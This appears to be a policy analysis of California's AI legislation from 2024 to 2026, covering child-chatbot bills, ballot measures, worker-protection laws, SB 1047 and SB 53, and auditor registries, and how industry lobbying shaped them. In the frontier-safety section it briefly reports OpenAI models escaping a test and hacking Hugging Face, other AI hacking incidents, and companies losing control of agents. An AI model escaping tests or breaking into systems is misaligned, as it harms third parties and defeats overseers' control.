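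The resemblance shows that Newsom agreed with the industry's central argument, but not that he got it from lobbyists. His staff had worked on SB 243 before the letter arrived, and anyone could have had the same worry about a test based on what a chatbot might foreseeably do. He also signed SB 243 over the objections of TechNet and the American Innovators Network. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) lists age verification and social media warnings among the other measures he approved. Lobbying could still have given him a respectable reason for a veto or assured him that the industry would welcome one, and TechNet did thank him for the veto.

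Newsom promised to work with legislators in 2026 on another bill that would build on SB 243. Common Sense Media blamed the technology lobby for the veto and acted without waiting for him.

### The rival ballot measures

That fall Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, with provisions similar to AB 1064's. OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, responded in December with a measure that largely repeated SB 243. Under both measures, the one with more votes would prevail. CalMatters reported that critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections.

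On January 9, 2026, the two sides merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said the measure would require companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks every year and undergo independent safety audits. It would also ban advertising aimed at children and stop chatbots from simulating romance with them. The attorney general would enforce it.

Common Sense Media gave up its proposals to ban student smartphones in schools and to bar minors from using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The merged measure instead required safeguards against such talk. This was a large concession because the abandoned chatbot rule, like AB 1064's test, was based on what a chatbot was capable of.

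In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained what the company gained. He said Common Sense Media had credibility with parents, voters and lawmakers, and that trust was important to the industry's "societal license to be able to operate". James Steyer said he would use whatever combination of strategies got protections into law.

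Gig economy companies spent $200 million on a successful ballot campaign in 2020. News reports differed on how many signatures the merged measure needed to get on the ballot. CalMatters gave 874,641, after correcting an earlier figure, and LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* gave 546,651. The higher figure matches California's threshold for a constitutional amendment, which is 8% of the votes in the last election for governor, and the lower matches the 5% threshold for an ordinary statute. CalMatters and Padilla both described the measure as a constitutional amendment in January, so the higher figure was correct then. The lower one would apply only if the measure's backers had since turned it into a statute.

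Other child safety groups objected to the measure's text and to how it was negotiated. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California told lawmakers that it would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that it defined "severe harms" too narrowly to include emotional distress caused by a chatbot. CITED's John Bennett complained that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that had lobbied alongside him. Bennett also warned that later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the Legislature, a serious problem for a law about a fast-changing technology.

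Padilla likewise wanted the issue settled in public hearings. Common Sense Media and OpenAI eventually halted the campaign, and the dispute returned to the Legislature.

### SB 1119 and its twin

Padilla introduced SB 1119 in February 2026, and his partners, Bauer-Kahan and Wicks, carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. Privacy committee staff wrote that both bills built on the framework in the ballot measure, so OpenAI had helped shape their starting point.

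The authors had two nearly identical bills, so one could still pass if the other stalled. The Senate passed SB 1119 39 to 0 on May 19, and the Assembly passed AB 2023 66 to 8 a week later, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) shows that the Assembly bill went to the inactive file at Padilla's request on August 30, once SB 1119 was close to passing.

Most of the children's groups were united again by July. Common Sense Media, CITED, Children Now, Encode and Mothers Against Media Addiction supported SB 1119. The Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego's law school, and Parent Collective withheld full support because they wanted language from a New York bill that built on AB 1064. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on chatbots that simulate affection or friendship with children.

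CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless Padilla amended it. TechNet argued that companies were still working out how to comply with SB 243, a law it had opposed, and that the new bill would create a second set of notices and crisis protocols. CalChamber's coalition called the word "sycophantic" pejorative and asked for a ban on specific conduct instead. OpenAI was on neither side's list in the July analysis, though it is a member of TechNet.

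### The summer amendments

According to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the June version of the bill required annual risk assessments and annual audits, with every audit report going to the attorney general. It also let a child who suffered actual harm sue for punitive damages. LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) shows that Padilla amended the bill on June 25, August 17 and August 28.

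According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the final text met several industry requests. Companies must assess risks before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, rather than every year. The audits remain, but the attorney general can obtain a report only for cause. The bill also removed SB 243's separate duties toward minors, which ended much of the overlap that TechNet had complained about.

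Padilla replaced the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with a list of conduct, including praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. This was close to what CalChamber's coalition had asked for. The list also covers expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship with the child and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The redraft therefore also gave children's groups much of the language they wanted on simulated intimacy.

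The rules on alerting parents weakened. The June version required a company to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child faced a substantial risk of any covered harm. Under the final law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can either notify the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must tell a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

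Some rules became stricter. The June text would have blocked push notifications at night and during school hours, while the final law keeps them off at all times unless a parent turns them on. TechNet also failed to get the default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day removed.

The August 28 amendments narrowed the grounds on which families could sue. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists the remaining grounds as violations involving crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and prohibited outputs. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, citing Politico, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had tried to speak with the governor that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman had any part in the amendments.

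OpenAI endorsed the bill the same day. In a letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), the company backed the audits, age checks and limits on advertising. It particularly emphasized memory, which it said helps ChatGPT recognize concerning patterns and support learning over time. The June version would have deleted children's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final version turns long-term memory off by default, but makes exceptions for safety and lets users aged 16 and 17 return to stored conversations.

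The company had less to lose by then, because ten days before the letter it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and a ban on romantic engagement. On August 31, the day the Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64 votes to 4, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) publicly urged Newsom to sign it. This endorsement came too late to explain the bill's easy passage through committee, though it may have made signing the bill easier for him.

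The governor signed SB 1119 on September 10. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the bill had broader support than another signed that day, which restricts social media for children under 16. Most of SB 1119's safety duties begin on July 1, 2027.

### What each side gained

| Subject | AB 1064, vetoed in 2025 | SB 1119, signed in 2026 | Closer to |
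|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' access | Barred unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Allowed, with safeguards | Industry |
| Harmful replies | Company had to rule them out | Company must take reasonable measures to prevent them | Industry |
| Chatbots covered | Had to ask unprompted emotional questions, among other tests | Must be capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship | Children's groups |
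| Time limits, memory and notifications | No specific rules | Protective defaults that only a parent can change | Children's groups |
| Risk assessments and audits | None | Both required | Children's groups |
| Lawsuits by families | Allowed | Allowed for actual harm from certain violations | Industry |

SB 1119 also addressed the complaint about SB 243's knowledge requirement. Companies must use the age signal that phones and computers will send under AB 1043, a 2025 law by Wicks, or use a fallback method. Companies that do neither must give every user the protections meant for children.

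The row on coverage is surprising because Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 for its breadth, and the industry's objection to breadth applied at least as well to SB 1119, which he signed. SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which TechNet said includes general-purpose assistants that a 17-year-old might use for schoolwork. Privacy committee staff agreed that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots, although Judiciary Committee staff treated them as a different kind of product. But a company whose assistant falls under SB 1119 can keep offering it to teenagers if it adds the safeguards, while under AB 1064 it might have had to shut them out.

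## Worker protection, frontier safety and copyright bills

As he did with the chatbot bills, Newsom vetoed a bill on automated management in 2025 and signed its successor in 2026. He had also vetoed a safety bill for the largest AI models in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025. Comparing the versions shows which requirements on companies were dropped, although the politics of AI also changed between them.

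### Firing by software

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or fire a worker. It would also have made employers notify workers in writing about the systems they used in a much wider range of decisions, including those on pay, schedules and promotion.

Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He objected that it was overly broad and would prevent even innocuous uses of AI, according to Dan Walters's column *Union leaders warn Newsom their campaign support hinges on his AI stance*.

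McNerney brought back the central rule in SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The California Labor Federation, formally the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), said the law requires human oversight and corroborating data before an employer disciplines or fires someone with the help of AI. For example, a warehouse manager cannot fire a worker based only on a low productivity score from software.

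As it moved through the Legislature, SB 947 lost an appeals process and workers' right to sue to make an employer follow the law, and it stopped covering contractors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), an early version of a CalMatters story. SB 7, which was vetoed, had covered contractors, so it would have given more protection to a delivery driver who isn't an employee. Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president, said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill".

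CalChamber led the opposition. It complained of "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" that would make compliance difficult, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Newsom had raised a similar objection to SB 7, but he signed this bill. The complaint had some merit, because it can be hard to say how closely a manager must examine a score before the decision counts as the manager's rather than the software's. But a ban on relying *solely* on software still lets an employer use almost any tool if a person makes the decision and has other evidence for it.

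### The unions' warning to Newsom

At a press conference near the Capitol on February 4, 2026, union leaders said Newsom would have to address AI's effects on workers if he wanted to be president, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026). AFL-CIO national president Liz Shuler attended, as did labor leaders from Nevada and other states important in the Democratic primaries, whose presence made the warning more credible. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported that they also drew attention to his close relationships in Silicon Valley.

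A presidential campaign could also have given Newsom a reason to side with the industry. Julie Salley, a consultant to the Privacy committee, told students that week that she would not want to be the governor who caused a recession, especially if she might run for federal office, according to San Jose Inside's *Union Leaders Tell Newsom to Regulate AI*.

In May, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare workers and small businesses for disruption by AI. In September, while he was deciding on the bills, Shuler wrote to him to support nine of them, which she called "a floor". Newsom signed seven of the nine and vetoed two (Johnson 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). An AFL-CIO spokesman said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

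The unions' campaign is a plausible reason for the change. They made a public threat, named the bills they wanted and got most of them from a governor who had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before. But their success also depended on how the bills had changed by September.

AB 1331, on workplace surveillance, is the clearest example. CalChamber (2026), which opposed the bill, said in its July list of bills that it would effectively prohibit security cameras and anti-theft devices at work. The bill had then been on the Senate's inactive file since September 2025. The version Newsom signed bans employers' surveillance tools in workplace bathrooms, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). It counts as one victory in the unions' total, the same as SB 947.

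AB 1883 kept more of its substance and bars employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or collect data from their brains. CalChamber had warned that the bill's wording might cover ordinary security cameras. In an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026), Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center called the new worker laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said much more remained to be done.

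The two bills Newsom vetoed were about health care. SB 903 would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a licensed professional to interpret the result. AB 2575 would have protected health workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation. Newsom did sign AB 1979, which leaves clinical decisions to licensed professionals. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) pointed out that clinicians kept the right to use their judgment but did not get the protections for disagreeing with an algorithm. A nurse whose employer expects staff to follow the software may find that right hard to use.

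### CalChamber's five AI cost drivers

In April 2026 CalChamber added five AI bills to its list of cost drivers. Its president, Jennifer Barrera, said the bills would worsen the state's affordability crisis and weaken industries that generate billions of dollars in tax revenue.

| Bill | CalChamber's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2027 | Would create major barriers to building or improving workplace technology | Died in Assembly Appropriations in May |
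| SB 951 | Would greatly expand the notices employers give when technology reduces staff | Signed |
| AB 1979 | Would ban AI health care tools from work involving professional judgment | Signed after amendments |
| AB 2575 | Would impose unworkable disclosure and liability rules on health care AI | Vetoed |
| SB 1011 | Would burden utilities' automated systems, including those for emergencies | Stalled on the Senate's inactive file in May |

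Two of the five bills, AB 1979 and SB 951, became law. CalChamber had stopped opposing AB 1979 by July because amendments had eased its oversight requirements and replaced its liability provisions. Of the four bills CalChamber still opposed, only SB 951 passed and got the governor's signature. It gives workers more information about layoffs caused by AI and directs the state to study AI's effect on hiring.

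SB 947 and AB 1898 were also labeled cost drivers. AB 1898, which would have required employers to give notice of the technologies they used at work, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee on the same day as AB 2027. Counting SB 947 and AB 1898, three of the seven AI bills with the label became law.

The session looks better for business by these figures than by the unions' seven out of nine, mostly because the two counts start at different stages. All nine union bills had reached the governor, so the unions' score excludes any bill that failed earlier. CalChamber's list dates from April, when a bill could still die in Appropriations without a recorded floor vote.

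### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, Wiener's 2024 bill, covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used a very large amount of computing power. Its supporters feared that such models could help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator opposed SB 1047, as did CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI argued that Congress should set rules for the most powerful models. Investors and Meta were especially worried that developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter, might be liable for what others did with the models. Anthropic asked for amendments and got several. It then told Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it.

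Newsom said in his veto that the bill would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). He then asked a group of academics to recommend an approach. They favored transparency in their June 2025 report, and Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53.

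| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developer must write, publish and follow one | Large developers must publish and follow one |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
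| Safety incidents | Report to the attorney general | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

SB 53 kept most of the earlier bill's disclosure rules but dropped most of its rules on what a developer could build or release. It also kept a threshold based on the computing power used in training, although Newsom had criticized that kind of size test. He seems to have objected less to measuring size than to how much the earlier bill required of models above the threshold.

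The audits lasted longer than the other dropped provisions. Wiener's bill still required them in the summer of 2025, but he removed them before the final vote.

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, an AI safety policy nonprofit, sponsored SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. CalChamber, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Andreessen Horowitz objected that a state law on how companies develop AI could squeeze out startups, though the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European ones. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

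How demanding SB 53 becomes will depend partly on how the state implements it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a coauthor, helped lead the group Newsom convened after the 2024 veto.

### When developers asked for more regulation

In August 2026, OpenAI changed its position and asked California to strengthen SB 53 after OpenAI's own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

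The next month it supported two bills on AI auditors, which Bauer-Kahan and McNerney had paired in June. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and sets standards for their independence. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the assessments that companies need to comply with state law. McNerney's SB 813 sets criteria for recognizing independent organizations that can verify AI systems.

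The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, opposed both bills because California would be creating its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. CalChamber opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it, and questioned whether a new commission would have the expertise to oversee auditors. Industry opponents of AB 1018 had complained that auditors would not have to meet any standard of care. The new laws partly address that complaint, but these associations did not want California to write the standards.

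Newsom signed both bills on September 9. They regulate auditors but do not require audits; that requirement has to come from another law, such as SB 1119. Illinois went further in July by requiring the largest developers to get annual independent audits, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) noted. OpenAI therefore conceded less by supporting the California bills than it would have by supporting the audit requirement removed from SB 53.

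On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) contrasted the order with Newsom's veto of tougher rules two years earlier.

In October Anthropic, one of the companies that SB 53 regulates, wrote to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). SB 1047, which the industry helped to defeat in 2024, would have let the attorney general ask a court for such an order, but SB 53 does not.

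On October 27, Bauer-Kahan chaired an oversight hearing on SB 53. Lawmakers questioned AI executives and outside experts about cases in which companies had lost control of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Bauer-Kahan said it was not acceptable to release models "into the wild, and then accept the consequences". She promised a comprehensive package of bills once the Legislature returned.

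The lawmakers also asked AI companies to help write the new rules. If the companies accept, much of their influence will come before a bill exists, so comparing position letters with later amendments will not reveal that influence.

### A copyright bill that divided the industry's critics

AB 412, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, would require developers of generative AI to document the copyrighted works they used to train a model and who owns them. CalChamber called this technically infeasible and said it would hurt smaller companies and startups, expose proprietary information and interfere with pending lawsuits.

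The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also opposed the bill in 2025. It argued that the bill would strengthen the companies it was meant to restrain, because a small developer could not identify the owner of every work in a huge collection of text and images, while the largest companies could afford to try. EFF also wanted the courts to decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, which needs no permission.

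EFF did not always side with business. It counted SB 947 and AB 1883 among the session's victories and credited its "labor partners" (Alajaji, 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*). It opposed AB 412 because of its long-standing concern that strict copyright rules limit new technology and speech.

Performers and artists who supported the bill replied that they could not license their work, or sue over its use, if developers kept their training data secret. This is a strong reply to the argument about the courts, since an artist needs some evidence of copying before a court can decide whether it was fair. It is a weaker reply to the argument about cost, because identifying owners is expensive even for a developer willing to disclose its data.

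The Assembly passed AB 412 in 2025, and Bauer-Kahan made it a two-year bill. By July 2026 it had reached the Senate Appropriations Committee, which was due to hear it on August 3. Opposition to the bill was broader than one would expect from the industry's lobbying budget.

### Why outcome counts cannot isolate lobbying

The 2025 and 2026 bills are not a fair test of lobbying, because more than the amount of pressure differed between them. Besides the unions' campaign, a series of incidents in which AI systems hacked into computers had put AI safety in the headlines by September 2026. A Pew Research Center poll published in August found that job loss was the main reason Americans gave for being concerned about AI. Newsom was also in his last months as governor, so he had less need to consider the next legislative session and more reason to think about voters outside California.

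The governor's decisions on September 30, 2026 allow a better comparison, because the politics were the same for all of them. He signed AB 1979, on which CalChamber had become neutral, and vetoed AB 2575, which it had opposed as a cost driver. Those two decisions alone would suggest that CalChamber's opposition mattered a great deal, but he also signed SB 947 and SB 951, which it had called cost drivers too. The health bills also differed in substance, so even this comparison cannot separate the effect of lobbying from the governor's view of the texts.
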